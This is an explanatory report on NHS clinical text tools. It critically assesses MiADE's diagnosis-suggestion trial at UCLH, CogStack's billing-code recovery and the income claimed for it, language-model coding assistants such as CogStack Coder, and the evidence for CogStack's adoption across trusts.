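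MiADE and Epic exchange notes in a standard format for clinical documents, but Jiang-Kells and colleagues found that UCLH's coding preferences and settings differed from the template Epic gives outside developers, and that nobody had documented many of the differences. As a result, some data arrived wrongly. The team spent a disproportionate amount of time consulting different groups of staff and working out by trial and error how the hospital's test copy of Epic read and wrote entries. Another hospital adopting MiADE would have to repeat much of this work because its settings would differ too.

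The team also could not design the screen. NoteReader controls the order of the suggestions and the buttons beside them, and it shows the suggestions only when the doctor saves the note. The team had to put a number in front of each diagnosis to keep the list in the same order as the note.

The most serious omission when MiADE launched was medicines and allergies. The team left them out because problems with the Epic connection remained unsolved, and it had not yet tested how accurately MiADE extracts them. MiADE includes software for both, but they are harder to transfer to Epic than diagnoses. A doctor may type only a drug's name, while Epic's drug dictionary may require a specific product and strength, so MiADE has to convert one to the other. For an allergy, it has to link the substance to the reaction, the severity and whether it is a true allergy or an intolerance.

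Launching without medicines and allergies narrowed the trial, whose main measure was to be the number of diagnoses, medicines and allergies that doctors recorded. It also removed one of the most persuasive reasons for the project. NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Medical information AI Data Extractor (MiADE)* gives the example of a computer that stops a doctor from prescribing a drug to which the patient is allergic. However, clinicians told McErlean and colleagues that medicines and allergies were already easier to enter than problems, so MiADE still launched with the part that doctors found hardest.

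An earlier version of the protocol, University College London's *Feasibility study of 'MiADE' point of care natural language processing* (2023), scheduled MiADE to be switched on in September 2023 and the study to finish by November. The investigators got access on 14 February 2024 and the other participants on 26 February, three and a half years after the award.

### Ten diagnoses in fourteen seconds

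The team also measured how much time MiADE might save. Five doctors entered lists of ten problems into Epic, first with its ordinary search of SNOMED CT terms and then with MiADE. The ordinary method took 132.3 seconds on average and MiADE took 14.4 seconds, 89% less. The slowest doctor's times for two lists fell from 160 and 226 seconds to 24 and 28 seconds.

Jiang-Kells and colleagues designed this test to find the largest possible saving. Every problem in the simulated notes was written as its exact SNOMED CT name, without misspellings or unusual abbreviations, so the doctors did not have to reject anything or add anything by hand.

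MiADE could also save much less time in clinics than in the test. In the test it saved about 12 seconds per diagnosis, or two minutes on a list of ten, but doctors in the trial recorded about one diagnosis per visit. Between 26 February and 8 May 2024, MiADE processed 1,645 notes, and doctors added 317 of its suggestions to the records of 111 patients. At 12 seconds each, those suggestions would have saved doctors about an hour in total, while processing the notes took about an hour and a half at 3.25 seconds each.

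This is a rough comparison, because a doctor can do something else while the server works, and saving time was only one of the aims. Still, it fits clinicians' reports to the researchers that MiADE made documentation take longer overall.

### A year of live use

The researchers advertised the trial by email, on the intranet and at clinical meetings, and 85 clinicians signed up: 52 resident doctors, 27 consultants and six others, including two GPs and a midwife. Half of them had access for at least 270 days, but only 24 of the 85 ever received a suggestion. Of these, 14 saw outpatients, fewer than the protocol's minimum of 25. On average, 5.6 clinicians used MiADE each week for the first five weeks, and 1.4 each week after that.

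In those first weeks, MiADE suggested symptoms and other findings as well as diagnoses, and it could return one item from outside the headed sections. Clinicians accepted 192 of 850 suggestions (22.6%). A month after the launch, the team held a focus group with eight clinicians. On 15 April, the team changed the filter so that MiADE suggested only diagnoses, and only from sections with a relevant heading. Clinicians then accepted 309 of 420 suggestions (73.6%).

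Based on weekly averages, each clinician who used MiADE in a given week saw about 27 suggestions and accepted about six before the filter became stricter. Afterwards, each saw about seven and accepted about five. These approximate figures suggest that the change mostly hid suggestions that doctors would not have accepted. However, the team could not count the diagnoses that doctors had typed in prose but MiADE no longer suggested.

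The higher acceptance rate overstates the improvement, because the clinicians who disliked MiADE had probably already stopped using it. Weekly use fell at about the start of April, two weeks before the new, stricter filter was introduced, and did not recover afterwards. A team launching a similar tool would do better to start with a strict filter and loosen it later, since many users will judge the tool by its first few weeks.

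### Whether more diagnoses reached the record

McErlean and colleagues compared 12,309 outpatient visits to 40 of the clinicians, from November 2023 to February 2024 and for a year after the launch. They counted each patient once per period and included diagnoses entered as structured data within a week of the visit. The average rose from 0.665 to 0.904 diagnoses per visit, a 36% increase. After allowing for changes over time and differences between clinicians, they estimated 23.7% more diagnoses per visit (95% confidence interval 14.4% to 33.7%), which is the trial's headline result.

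Of the 40 clinicians, 26 never used MiADE. They make a useful comparison:

| | 14 users, before | 14 users, after | 26 non-users, before | 26 non-users, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | 1,342 | 3,408 | 2,639 | 4,920 |
| Diagnoses recorded | 1,081 | 3,525 | 1,567 | 4,001 |
| Diagnoses that came through MiADE | 0 | 429 | 0 | 0 |
| Diagnoses per visit | 0.81 | 1.03 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Visits with at least one diagnosis | 49.6% | 54.0% | 41.0% | 40.1% |

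After the launch, the users recorded 0.22 more diagnoses per visit and the non-users recorded 0.21 more. Over the users' 3,408 visits, the difference is roughly 30 diagnoses in a year. The non-users had a larger percentage increase, over a third compared with 28%, because they started from a lower rate. The regression found no significant difference between the two groups (p = 0.659).

Counting MiADE's own entries leads to a similar conclusion. At their old rate, all 40 clinicians together would have recorded about 5,540 diagnoses in the year after the launch. They recorded 7,526, nearly 2,000 more. MiADE supplied 429 of these, so it can directly account for at most about a fifth of the increase, and less if doctors would have entered some of those diagnoses anyway.

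The best evidence in MiADE's favour is in the last row of the table. The share of visits with at least one recorded diagnosis rose among users but not among non-users. The difference, about 150 extra visits with a coded diagnosis, is what one would expect if MiADE helped doctors who seldom coded anything. But there were only 14 users, and one or two of them changing their habits could have produced it.

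Taking part in the study probably also raised the figures for everyone. All 40 clinicians had volunteered for a study of problem lists, the training explained why the lists matter, and people often change how they work when they know that researchers are watching. The protocol included an extra eight-week period from before clinicians joined, to measure this effect. The published analysis instead uses a single "before" period, which started almost two months before recruitment opened on 27 December 2023 and ran until the launch. That period covers only one winter, whereas the "after" period covers a whole year. McErlean and colleagues acknowledge that the trial also had no control group.

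A September 2025 preprint of the trial, *Clinical evaluation of a natural language processing system*, attributed the 36% rise to "outpatient users" in its abstract. In the published paper, that figure covers users and non-users combined. The published abstract more cautiously links the rise to the period after the launch, but the paper's summary box still says the tool "increased the recording of outpatient diagnoses", a claim the trial does not support.

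Recording of diagnoses did not improve on the wards. The researchers checked whether the diagnoses that clinical coders had assigned for billing also appeared on the patient's problem list by discharge. The share that did fell from 8.9% (113 of 1,263) before the launch to 5.1% (170 of 3,336) afterwards. The number of diagnoses recorded per patient did not change significantly. So few ward doctors used MiADE that it is unlikely to have caused the fall.

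The trial's planners had expected a much higher starting figure. They based their calculations on the UCLH audit, in which problem lists held 62% of diagnoses, and hoped to detect a rise to 70%. The trial's 8.9% is not directly comparable with the audit's 62%, because the audit checked problem lists against patients' notes and the trial checked them against billing codes. Even so, such a low figure suggests that some teams hardly kept problem lists. McErlean and colleagues think that too few doctors in each department used MiADE to change the department's habits, and that these doctors often left, because resident doctors change posts every four to six months.

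### Why clinicians used it or ignored it

In the survey before the launch, more than 85% of respondents rated it as important to record problems, medicines and allergies as structured data. But only 18 of 39 said they always or usually used problem lists in clinic, and only 10 of 40 said they did so on ward rounds. All seven clinicians whom a researcher observed in clinic preferred free text.

Their reasons had more to do with the problem lists than with the effort of typing. Many did not trust the lists, which they found inaccurate, incomplete or full of minor items. In the focus group, one clinician described a list that mixes current and past problems as "just a big pile of stuff". Others were unsure whether to enter a diagnosis when they first suspected it or only after confirming it, and many did not see the lists as part of their job. Some preferred a typed note because colleagues could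 not alter it. Faster entry does not address most of these objections, and doctors who never consult the problem list gain little from adding to it.

Twelve clinicians answered the survey after the launch, and half called MiADE very or moderately useful. Those who had rarely entered structured data liked it most. Some specialists, who normally coded only the conditions they treated, said it prompted them to add others. Clinicians who already kept good problem lists preferred their usual method. This was a problem for the trial, because volunteers for a study of health records are likely to include many who already use them well.

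Others complained of wrong suggestions, missed diagnoses or codes that were too general for their specialty. Some did not know they had MiADE, although they had signed up for the study and the switch was on their screen.

The researchers also interviewed 16 patients. They were satisfied with how their doctors used the computer and noticed no change after the launch.

### What a doctor's check is worth

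MiADE's safety depends mainly on clinicians checking its suggestions. Jiang-Kells and colleagues consider its mistakes unlikely to cause harm because a clinician reviews each suggestion before it enters the record. The leaflet for participating clinicians, *Feasibility study of 'MiADE' point of care natural language processing* (2023), warned of incorrect suggestions and told them to verify every entry. But the hazard workshops had already identified a risk that clinicians would not check suggestions properly.

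There are good reasons to trust the check in MiADE's case. The reviewer has just written the note, still remembers the patient and can see the note on the same screen. Clinicians rejected most of the suggestions in the first weeks, so they were clearly looking at them.

However, only one clinician described reviewing the suggestions as an important step to keep errors out of the record, and several wanted more of the coding to be automatic. Checking may also become less careful as the tool improves, because a doctor who accepts three suggestions in four has less reason to look closely than one who has to reject three in four. In the speed test, the doctors spent under a second and a half on each diagnosis, which is long enough to recognise a familiar condition but perhaps not to notice that the code is for a slightly different one.

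A doctor who looks only at the suggestions will also overlook any diagnosis MiADE has missed. If doctors come to assume the suggestions are complete, they may stop adding missing diagnoses by hand.

Nobody reported a patient safety incident related to MiADE during the trial. This is reassuring but weak evidence of safety, because clinicians accepted only 501 suggestions in the year. Even if staff had noticed and reported every harmful entry, finding none in 501 would be compatible with a true rate of about one in 170. Some harmful entries may also have gone unreported, because staff would have had to spot a wrong diagnosis, perhaps months later, and connect it with MiADE.

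McErlean and colleagues could not measure the tool's accuracy in live use because MiADE does not keep the text it analyses. The finished notes are still in Epic, so a researcher with the right permissions could check a sample of the 501 entries against them. This would show how many errors the doctors missed, which is the most useful thing the trial did not establish about the safeguard.

### After the trial

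McErlean and colleagues recommend that senior clinicians make structured recording an expected part of professional practice, and that hospitals train the doctors who use such tools and keep working with them. They also want clinicians to help design future versions. This advice follows from what the clinicians said, but the trial did not test it. A department whose consultants all insisted on accurate problem lists might see better recording without MiADE, and it would also be the fairest place to test whether MiADE adds anything.

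The original plan was to improve MiADE after the UCLH trial, test it at Great Ormond Street and eventually offer it to other hospitals and GP surgeries. The trial took place only at UCLH. Its protocol proposed two upgrades for May and August 2024, but McErlean and colleagues describe only the filter change in April. Other trusts can install the code for free, although its licence forbids selling it as a managed service. They would need to train the models on their own notes and repeat the work on their own record system.

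The trial ended on 31 March 2025. UCLH had approved MiADE for an evaluation, so keeping it in routine use would presumably have required a further decision, money from the trust's budget and a team to maintain it. McErlean and colleagues discuss validating future versions, and UKRI's *£13 million for 22 AI for health research projects* includes a grant to improve real-time capture of structured data from clinical text. Neither the published results nor the trial's registry entry, last updated in February 2026, states whether doctors at UCLH can still switch MiADE on.

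## Clinical coding: the use that brought hospitals income

Billing codes earn a hospital income directly, unlike the problem lists that MiADE was meant to improve. Software that finds a procedure nobody coded can raise a trust's income in the same year, and CogStack's developers have reported larger sums for this use than for any other. Coding software also faces fewer obstacles than a bedside tool. Clinical coders at King's already had permission to read identifiable notes, and a wrong billing code rarely changes what happens on a ward.

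### How a letter becomes a payment

NHS hospitals record diagnoses with ICD-10, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, and procedures with OPCS-4, a British classification. A program called a grouper then sorts each stay or appointment into a healthcare resource group (HRG), a category of treatments that are clinically similar and cost about the same.

Under the 2026/27 rules in NHS England's *Annex B* (2026), if an outpatient appointment includes a procedure with its own outpatient price, the trust earns that price instead of the attendance price. The attendance price depends on the specialty and on whether the visit was a first appointment or a follow-up.

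Take an invented letter from a fracture clinic:

*Wrist fracture, five weeks. Wires removed in clinic today, wound clean. Review in four weeks.*

If staff record an outpatient visit only as an orthopaedic follow-up, the trust earns the attendance price, say £80. Software that searches the letter finds "Wires removed", and the word "today" indicates that the removal was done, not just planned. The software suggests the OPCS-4 code for removing the wires, and a member of staff reads the line and confirms it. If that code puts the visit in a healthcare resource group (HRG) priced at £200, the trust earns £120 more. If the procedure has no outpatient price, the payment stays at £80 and the code only improves the record.

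Both prices are made up, but real gaps can be larger. *From coding to clinical nurse specialist*, an article about a gynaecology department, gives an older price of up to £825 for an outpatient hysteroscopy, in which a clinician looks inside the womb with a camera.

Trusts do not always receive the extra £120. NHS England's *NHS provider payment mechanisms* (2026) explains that most trusts receive a fixed sum for the year plus a variable amount for planned treatment. National prices apply to the variable part, but only up to an agreed level of activity. NHS England's *2026/27 NHS Payment Scheme FAQs* (2026) adds that payment is based on the data as they stand at a quarterly freeze, so a procedure found after that date presumably brings no extra payment. Where a trust treats few patients from an area, with activity normally worth £1.5 million a year or less, it gets a single block payment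 that coding does not change during the year.

### Why coders cover the wards and not the clinics

Professional coders handle inpatient stays because the evidence is scattered and the price of the stay depends on what they find. Health Catalyst reports that coders at Guy's and St Thomas' process about 380,000 inpatient episodes a year and check up to six sources for each, some handwritten. Au Yeung and colleagues cite an estimate that a department of 25 to 30 coders codes more than 20,000 cases a month. That is roughly 35 cases per coder per working day, or 13 minutes each.

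Coders do not have to do the same for outpatients, and HFMA notes that there are too few of them to cover the millions of appointments. It is therefore up to the clinic to record procedures, for example on a checklist that staff complete after the visit. A surgeon who has already dictated a letter about the wires has little reason to record them again.

Outpatient visits are also easier for software to code than inpatient stays, because most specialties perform a limited and predictable range of procedures. The CogStack team built a tool that searches the notes of an appointment and suggests codes, and an appointed person selects the right one. Clinical coders helped design the process and tested the suggestions during set-up. The tool learns from each selection which phrases go with which codes.

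HFMA calls the tool "My Aid", which may be a mishearing of MiADE. But the tool it describes suggests procedures for billing after the visit, whereas MiADE suggests diagnoses for the patient's record.

HFMA does not say who confirms the codes. NHS England's *Training for clinical coding only* says that all staff who code, including clinicians, must take courses in the national coding standards. If choosing from a list of suggestions counts as coding, a clinic would have to train whoever does it.

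### What the £1.2 million and the £2.5 million count

The King's figure comes from a test in one fracture clinic. The earliest account is a 2020 case study of CogStack for NHSX, then the NHS's technology unit. It names James Teo, a King's neurologist who later co-founded the company that sells CogStack. HDR UK, which supported CogStack's development, has published two versions, the later one in *CogStack information retrieval and extraction platform gives access to underused data*. NIHR Maudsley BRC gave another when it announced the company in December 2025. The result changed a little with each retelling:

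| Account | What the software found | What it was worth each year |
|---|---|---|
| NHSX case study, 2020 | The share of cases with accurately recorded procedures rose from about 10% to 30% within a month | £1,260,000 of "financial activity" |
| HDR UK, 2021 | Orthopaedic procedures that manual coding had missed | Revenue gain of over £1.25 million |
| HDR UK, later page | 20% more procedures identified | Revenue of £1.26 million |
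| NIHR Maudsley BRC, 2025 | Thousands of missing records, in 30 minutes | Savings of £1.2 million, dated to 2018 |

The first version is the most informative. A rise from 10% to 30% is a tripling, so "20% more" is wrong. "Financial activity" probably means the value of the recovered procedures at national prices, which may differ from what commissioners, the bodies that buy hospital care, paid. The figure also looks like a projection from a short test to a whole year. "Savings" is the least accurate description because the hospital did not spend any less.

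The sum is plausible. It works out at about £250 extra per missing record if there were 5,000 a year, or about £126 if there were 10,000. The 30 minutes presumably covers the software's search but not the time staff needed to check the results.

Much less is known about the £2.5 million. The company's announcement describes it as additional income to Guy's and St Thomas' in 2023 from more accurate coding of outpatient procedures. The announcement does not give the number of procedures or clinics, or say whether the figure allows for the cost of the software and the staff who confirmed the codes.

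CogStack's developers give a third figure, a gain of £2 million a year per trust, in the *Book of Abstracts* (2026) of HealTAC, a British conference on health text analysis. They cite HFMA's update, whose text explains why income rose but doesn't say by how much. The King's and Guy's figures average £1.85 million, so the £2 million may be that average rounded up.

All these figures come from people who built CogStack or organisations that supported it. No independent evaluation of either hospital's gain appears to have been published. Such an evaluation would not be hard to do, since an outside coder could check a random sample of the added codes against the letters, and the trust's finance department could compare the claims with what commissioners paid.

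### Whether the NHS gains anything

An obvious objection is that this income only moves money around within the NHS. An integrated care board, the local NHS body that buys most hospital care, has a limited budget, so an extra £2.5 million for Guy's and St Thomas' leaves £2.5 million less for other hospitals or community nursing. The NHS as a whole has saved nothing and has paid for the software. The tool does not free coders' time either, since they were not coding these appointments before.

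HFMA reasonably responds that income rose to the appropriate level for the treatment patients had received. A trust that removes wires but is paid only for a consultation has to cover the difference from other funds, and its commissioner is misinformed about what the clinic does. Under the payment rules, payment should promote transparency and data quality.

Better codes can also help with planning. HDR UK's *Using AI to make medical records more accurate* (2023) gives the example of a hospital that undercounts diabetes and ends up with too few diabetes nurses. GIRFT is an NHS programme that compares hospitals to improve care. According to its *Updated guidance for improving outpatient coding in four hospital dentistry specialties*, poorly defined treatment codes made it difficult to see where patients' outcomes varied.

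The reply is more convincing about planning than about payment. Payment would be fair only if every trust found its missing procedures. If only some have the software, money moves to them from trusts that do the same work but record it less well. Searching for missing procedures also corrects only omissions. Accurate billing would require an equally thorough search for codes that the notes do not support, and none of the accounts of CogStack mentions one.

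Wrong codes do not always change the payment, which is another reason to judge such tools by more than income. *Audit of clinical coding of major head and neck operations*, an older study of 34 operations, found that 47 of the 99 original procedure codes were incorrect. Six operations had no codes at all, which cost the hospital £15,300. But in 19 of the 34 cases the corrected codes led to the same HRG, so a project run purely for income would have no reason to fix those records, even though the data were often wrong.

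Coders tend to dislike the financial argument. In HFMA's *Coded message*, Carolyn Cooper, head of clinical coding at Guy's and St Thomas', says that coding "can't be about money" and that it matters because of patient care.

### Inpatient coding and the coders' part in it

Inpatient coding came later, when a few clinical coders who wanted to relieve the pressure on their profession began exploring it with the CogStack team. HFMA describes a screen that brings together the sources coders already consult and offers codes to choose from. Junior doctors check batches of episodes that the tool has coded, often as part of their own clinical audits, and learn which wording in their notes makes a stay hard to code.

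The CogStack team told HFMA that staff were apprehensive at first about AI in clinical coding. Involving coders in the design helped to win them over, and the team says those who use the tool have found great benefits. The team gives no figures for time saved or for how often coders reject a suggestion.

Coders had reason to worry, since some hospitals do plan to change their job. A case study hosted by the recruitment firm Evolution Jobs (2025) describes how University Hospitals of Northamptonshire intends to automate simple, high-volume work, starting with endoscopy, using 750,000 procedures that its staff have already coded. Coders would eventually move to validating the software's output. According to the case study, there are 700 to 750 endoscopy episodes a month, and a coder completes 25 episodes a day. At that rate, the first phase would replace about 29 days of work a month, or less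 than one and a half full-time posts.

Such software also needs maintenance. Northern Lincolnshire and Goole, a trust whose coding team was shrinking in 2019, wrote its own program to code patients who went home the same day. It quickly became unreliable, according to CHKS's *Transforming Clinical Coding with AI*. CHKS sold the trust a replacement, so it has an interest in this account, but the problem is a familiar one with home-made tools.

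### What the published tests cover

The main published test of CogStack's MedCAT software on this kind of work is *Machine learning-enabled multitrust audit of stroke comorbidities using natural language processing* (2021), by Shek and colleagues. Hospitals report every stroke admission to a national audit, including whether the patient also had atrial fibrillation, high blood pressure, diabetes or heart failure. Shek and colleagues compared the audit entries for 2,327 admissions to three NHS hospitals between January 2019 and April 2020 with what MedCAT extracted from the notes. They then reviewed 200 of the admissions by hand to see which source was right.

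The existing entries were good for the first three conditions and poor for heart failure. MedCAT did better on all four, mainly because it missed fewer cases.

This is respectable evidence that software can fill in a short list of common conditions at more than one hospital. It is weaker evidence about coding for payment, where a coder has to choose from thousands of codes and decide which diagnosis was the main reason for the stay. Au Yeung and colleagues nevertheless present the study as an example of AI-assisted coding that could save coders a lot of work. The reviewers were also the people testing the tool, and the comparison was with clinical audit entries, not the codes that coders had assigned.

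Even for one condition, finding mentions is not enough to show that a patient has it. Au Yeung and colleagues explain that a single mention of hypertension in a patient's whole history may come from one clinic visit when the patient was anxious. The team therefore counts a patient as having the condition only after a minimum number of mentions, and clinicians check the result by reading a sample of records.

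In June 2021 CogStack won money for a larger test from the Artificial Intelligence in Health and Care Award, a government scheme for testing AI in the NHS. According to King's College London's *CogStack wins an Artificial Intelligence in Health and Care Award* (2021), the project would measure the efficiency savings and improved performance that software could bring to clinical coding. Five trusts were to take part: South London and Maudsley, King's, Guy's and St Thomas', University Hospitals Birmingham and UCLH.

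The award was for measuring savings, but no results from the project appear to have been published by December 2026. After the award, the developers gave a figure for income at Guy's and St Thomas'. That figure doesn't measure savings, because a trust can earn more from better codes without its coders working any faster.

Other projects did not get as far as a test. The NHS AI Lab worked with the Royal Free Hospital in London and Kettering General Hospital to find out which open-source models could best support coders. The lab's *Clinical coding automation with the Royal Free and Kettering General* reports that the team abandoned the project because of problems with data access. CogStack's developers had an advantage in data access because their software already ran inside the hospitals.

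### Language models and CogStack Coder

Researchers treat automatic coding as an unusually hard classification problem, partly because one clinical note may need dozens of codes from a list of thousands, as *Automated ICD Classification of Psychiatric Diagnoses* (2026) notes. The paper describes one approach that trains a model first on the official definitions of 74,260 codes, then on real notes with their abbreviations and typing errors. That number of codes matches the American edition of ICD-10, which is several times larger than the edition the NHS uses, so a model's scores on American data do not directly show how well it would perform in the NHS.

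Test results also depend on how researchers score them. If a patient has left ventricular failure (I50.1) and the model chooses unspecified heart failure (I50.9), an exact-match score counts this as completely wrong. *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* (2025) therefore adds a score that accepts codes from the same branch of the classification. Near misses like this hardly matter for a count of heart patients, but a coder still has to correct them, and they can affect payment.

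Language models do better when they can look codes up. The titles of two papers cited in *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding* (2026) reflect this: *Large language models are poor medical coders* and *Large language models are good medical coders, if provided with tools*. De Almeida, de Camargo and colleagues (2025) tested the second idea in *Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors*. For each of 437 short clinical phrases in Brazilian Portuguese, a search engine retrieved likely matches from 73,563 labelled concepts, and 33 language models then picked a code from a primary care classification. The F1 score was above 0.8 for 28 of the models and above 0.85 for ten. Improving the search raised scores by up to four points.

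Much stronger models have come out since, so these scores probably underestimate what is possible now. But the models were given the phrases, whereas in a hospital they would first have to find them in a long record.

Two hospital projects abroad come closer to coders' real work:

- CliniCoCo, a tool in which software and coders work together, reached F1 scores of about 0.80 to 0.84 on records from two Chinese hospitals. The University of Glasgow reports that it cut coding time by 40% on average and made coders three times better at correcting missing codes.
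- In Singapore, the National University Health System uses a language model to summarise a patient's documents for coders, who still assign the codes. NUHS's *Meet Russell GPT* puts its accuracy at about 90% and says that the rest needs manual review. Unless the software can tell which tenth is wrong, somebody has to check everything.

Thio, Tang and colleagues presented CogStack Coder, the London team's attempt at the same problem, at the HealTAC conference in June 2026. They explain that CogStack's existing coding software cannot handle long and complicated inpatient stays. For each discharge summary, the new assistant searches the patient's other documents and uses MedGemma, Google's medical language model, to extract conditions and procedures. It then looks up matching codes in a stored copy of the NHS editions of ICD-10 and OPCS-4. The system can run on a hospital's own computers, so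 no notes need to leave the network.

The assistant has three features meant to catch invented or mistaken codes. It compares MedGemma's results with codes that MedCAT derives separately, shows the coder the words in the notes behind each code, and has the coder accept or reject every suggestion. The comparison is a sensible check, but it cannot catch a mistake that both programs make or something a doctor left out of the notes.

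An assistant that looks codes up is also easier to keep current. A new edition of OPCS-4 took effect on 1 April 2026, and the NHS's payment software will not assign a normal price group to a record that contains a retired code. Staff can update a lookup tool by loading the new list, but a program trained on years of past coding, like the one Northamptonshire plans, may keep suggesting old codes until somebody retrains it or filters its suggestions.

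Thio and colleagues have not yet reported any accuracy results. They built the assistant on MIMIC-IV, a public set of American hospital records, and have used no live NHS data. American hospitals do not use OPCS-4, so only a test on NHS records can show whether the assistant codes procedures correctly. The team is developing it with the coders at Guy's and St Thomas' and plans to evaluate it on both American and NHS records.

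The abstract's case for the tool also wrongly gives NHS coders a vacancy rate of 6.7%, with over 100,000 unfilled posts. A shortage on that scale can only describe the whole NHS workforce. Coders are still scarce, however. The Health Research Authority's *Using AI/ML to automate clinical coding within the NHS* describes a doctoral project at University Hospitals Plymouth, planned to last almost six years. The project starts from the premise that trained staff still code NHS records by hand and that there are not enough of them.

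## From an in-house service to a company: CogStack beyond its founding hospitals

The team behind the coding tools also takes requests from other departments. Au Yeung and colleagues describe an NLP service at King's and at Guy's and St Thomas', where clinicians bring a question about their patients and the service helps them train MedCAT to find the answer in the notes. Since December 2025 a company, CogStack Ltd, has been taking the platform to other hospitals. A new hospital can install the same code, but it has to find its own clinicians to teach the software local abbreviations. It is also unsettled whether one hospital may use a model trained on another's notes.

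### From a clinic's question to a number

Suppose a diabetes clinic wants to know how many of its patients have diabetic eye disease. The service would take the request through eight steps:

1. **Scope.** The clinic and the service decide whether the project is audit, research or operational work, and obtain the approvals for it.
2. **Patients.** The clinic supplies a list of patients, or the service runs an existing model over all the records and picks out people with diabetes.
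3. **Documents.** They choose which letters and notes to search, over what period, and which structured data to add. They mask identifying details if the project requires it.
4. **Codes.** They choose the SNOMED CT concepts to look for. A single code for diabetes would be too broad here, because the clinic needs eye disease counted separately.
5. **Annotation.** Clinicians mark those concepts in a sample of documents.
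6. **Training.** The service trains the model, usually on four-fifths of the marked documents, and keeps the rest for testing.
7. **Checking.** Staff review every disagreement between the model and the clinicians. If a clinician made the mistake, they correct the label and train the model again.
8. **Validation.** The service runs the model over all the chosen documents, counts the mentions for each patient and compares the result with records that clinicians have read by hand.

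Annotation often takes the most work, and it involves judgement. Au Yeung and colleagues give the example of a note that describes a tumour in the lung and then calls it "the cancer". A clinician who labels "cancer" as lung cancer is right about this patient, but the label is useful only to that project. Labelling it as malignancy lets later projects reuse the label. When several clinicians annotate, the service gives them some of the same documents and measures how often they agree.

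By late 2024 the service had collected 26,086 annotations covering 556 SNOMED CT concepts, an average of 47 each. That is less than 0.1% of the concepts in the UK edition. Training on unlabelled text covers many of the others, and doctors mostly use a small part of SNOMED CT. But a specialty new to the service will probably have to do its own labelling.

Companies in other industries often pay outside firms to label their data. Au Yeung and colleagues reject this for hospital notes because it risks a serious data breach and outsiders don't know the local jargon. Masking names first would reduce the privacy risk, though every masking tool misses some names, and it wouldn't help outsiders understand the jargon. The service therefore depends on clinicians who will give up time for repetitive labelling, and its most successful projects were those in which the clinicians had a problem of their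 own to solve.

As with AnonCAT, the seventh step could make a model look better than it is, because staff never recheck cases where the model and the clinician make the same mistake. The hand-read records in the eighth step are a stronger test if the clinicians read them without seeing the model's results.

### How many mentions make a diagnosis

The service also has to decide how many mentions are enough to conclude that a patient has a condition. As with the patient whose blood pressure rose because of anxiety at one appointment, a single mention of hypertension may be noise. Au Yeung and colleagues don't recommend a number, because each project has to find its own from the hand-read records. These invented figures show how the choice might work for 200 hand-read patients, of whom 80 have long-term hypertension:

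| Mentions required | Patients flagged | Correctly flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 78 | 71% | 98% |
| 3 | 80 | 72 | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | 50 | 49 | 98% | 61% |

One mention of hypertension might be enough for inviting someone to a free check, but a team estimating how common the condition is would do better to require three.

Any fixed threshold treats patients unequally. Someone referred last month may have only two letters and cannot reach a threshold of three. Someone who has attended for 15 years may reach ten because doctors kept copying one old error from letter to letter. The right threshold also depends on how many documents a platform holds. At UCLH just over half of the documents came from archives, so a threshold that worked there could miss many patients at a hospital that had loaded only its current notes. A hospital that adopts another's model therefore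 still needs to read some of its own records by hand.

### Who timed the medication reviews

One of the most quoted benefits of CogStack is faster medication review at South London and Maudsley, where pharmacists review the drugs that psychiatric patients have taken over many years. Much of that history is in notes and letters. HFMA reported in 2024 that the time for a review had fallen from around an hour to 20 minutes, with more time saved for complex patients, but did not say who had measured this.

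The only published measurement seems to be in *VIEWER* (Wang, Codling and colleagues, 2025), a paper by the tool's own developers. VIEWER is a set of dashboards that show each patient's medicines, symptoms and care over time. A pharmacist used it to repeat three reviews that another pharmacist had already completed. Each took 10 to 20 minutes, compared with one to two hours the first time.

VIEWER listed all 20 antipsychotics, antidepressants and mood stabilisers that the first pharmacist had found, plus four more. One was an antidepressant that the patient had tried but the first review had left out. The other three were treatments that doctors had considered but never started. Wrongly listing a drug in the history could make a patient look ready too soon for clozapine, which doctors usually try only after other antipsychotics have failed.

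Three reviews are too few to estimate an average time saving. Wang and colleagues call the test preliminary, and they checked the lists of drugs but not the pharmacist's final advice. Later accounts nevertheless give a larger saving. When NIHR Maudsley BRC announced the company, it put the saving at more than two hours per review, which is longer than most reviews originally took.

The announcement also credits "CogStack AI" with reading the records, but Wang and colleagues describe a combination of CogStack and tools from CRIS. The CRIS rules and models, which use the GATE toolkit, extract drugs and symptoms. CogStack stores the results and provides the search engine and dashboards. The time saved is therefore evidence for the platform as a whole, but provides little evidence about MedCAT itself.

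The evidence that staff use VIEWER routinely is stronger than the evidence that it saves time. More than 1,000 staff and partners had tested or used it by early 2025. A team of six relied on it to organise annual physical health checks for about 51,000 current patients. One care team completed more of the measurements in the two months after it adopted the tool, but there was no comparison group, so extra attention to the checks may explain part of the rise.

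Research and care had separate approvals. The CRIS Oversight Committee approved development on de-identified data, and the CogStack Oversight Committee approved the prototype that included patients' names. The team also completed a DPIA and a clinical risk assessment. Clinical staff see identifiable records in VIEWER only if they already have access to them in the trust's main system, while managers and researchers see a de-identified version.

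### Sixteen trusts, by the developers' count

The first large claim about CogStack's spread is doubtful. In March 2021, HDR UK reported that the Office for Life Sciences, a government unit, had awarded £16 million to take the platform to 11 further trusts. Killgore's article *Innovation* (2021), written for the medical defence organisation MDDUS, repeated the claim that December.

The same office had given £16 million to a London centre for medical imaging and AI in August 2020. King's College London's *£16m grant awarded to the AI Centre to grow NHS AI capabilities* (2020) explains that the money would extend the centre's network from four trusts to 11 and pay for computing equipment, a platform for analysing data across hospitals, and AI-enabled MRI and ultrasound machines. The announcement does not mention CogStack, but the funder, the sum and the number of trusts all match, so this is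 probably the same grant. If so, only seven of the trusts were new, and most of the money was not for CogStack.

CogStack won its own award in June 2021, for the test of coding software at five trusts. NHS England's *Round 2 AI in Health and Care Awards* lists it under Phase 3, the stage for first tests in real health services. The independent evaluations described in NHS England's *Evaluation for Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Health and Care Award* belong to Phase 4, which may be why no outside evaluator seems to have reported on the CogStack test.

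HFMA counted three more London providers in 2024, without naming them. The company's launch announcement added a list of places in December 2025 and called the products "adopted and evaluated" there, without saying which hospital had done which. On the same day, UCLB's *CogStack launches its AI technology to transform global healthcare data* (2025), from the company that commercialises University College London's research, described the same places simply as adopters. The evidence outside London is thin:

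| Place | What the announcements state | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|
| Birmingham | Part of the 2021 coding award; on the 2025 list | No published results from the award, and no public account of live use seems to exist |
| Manchester | Adoption under way in 2021; on the 2025 list | The announcements name no hospital, department or number of users |
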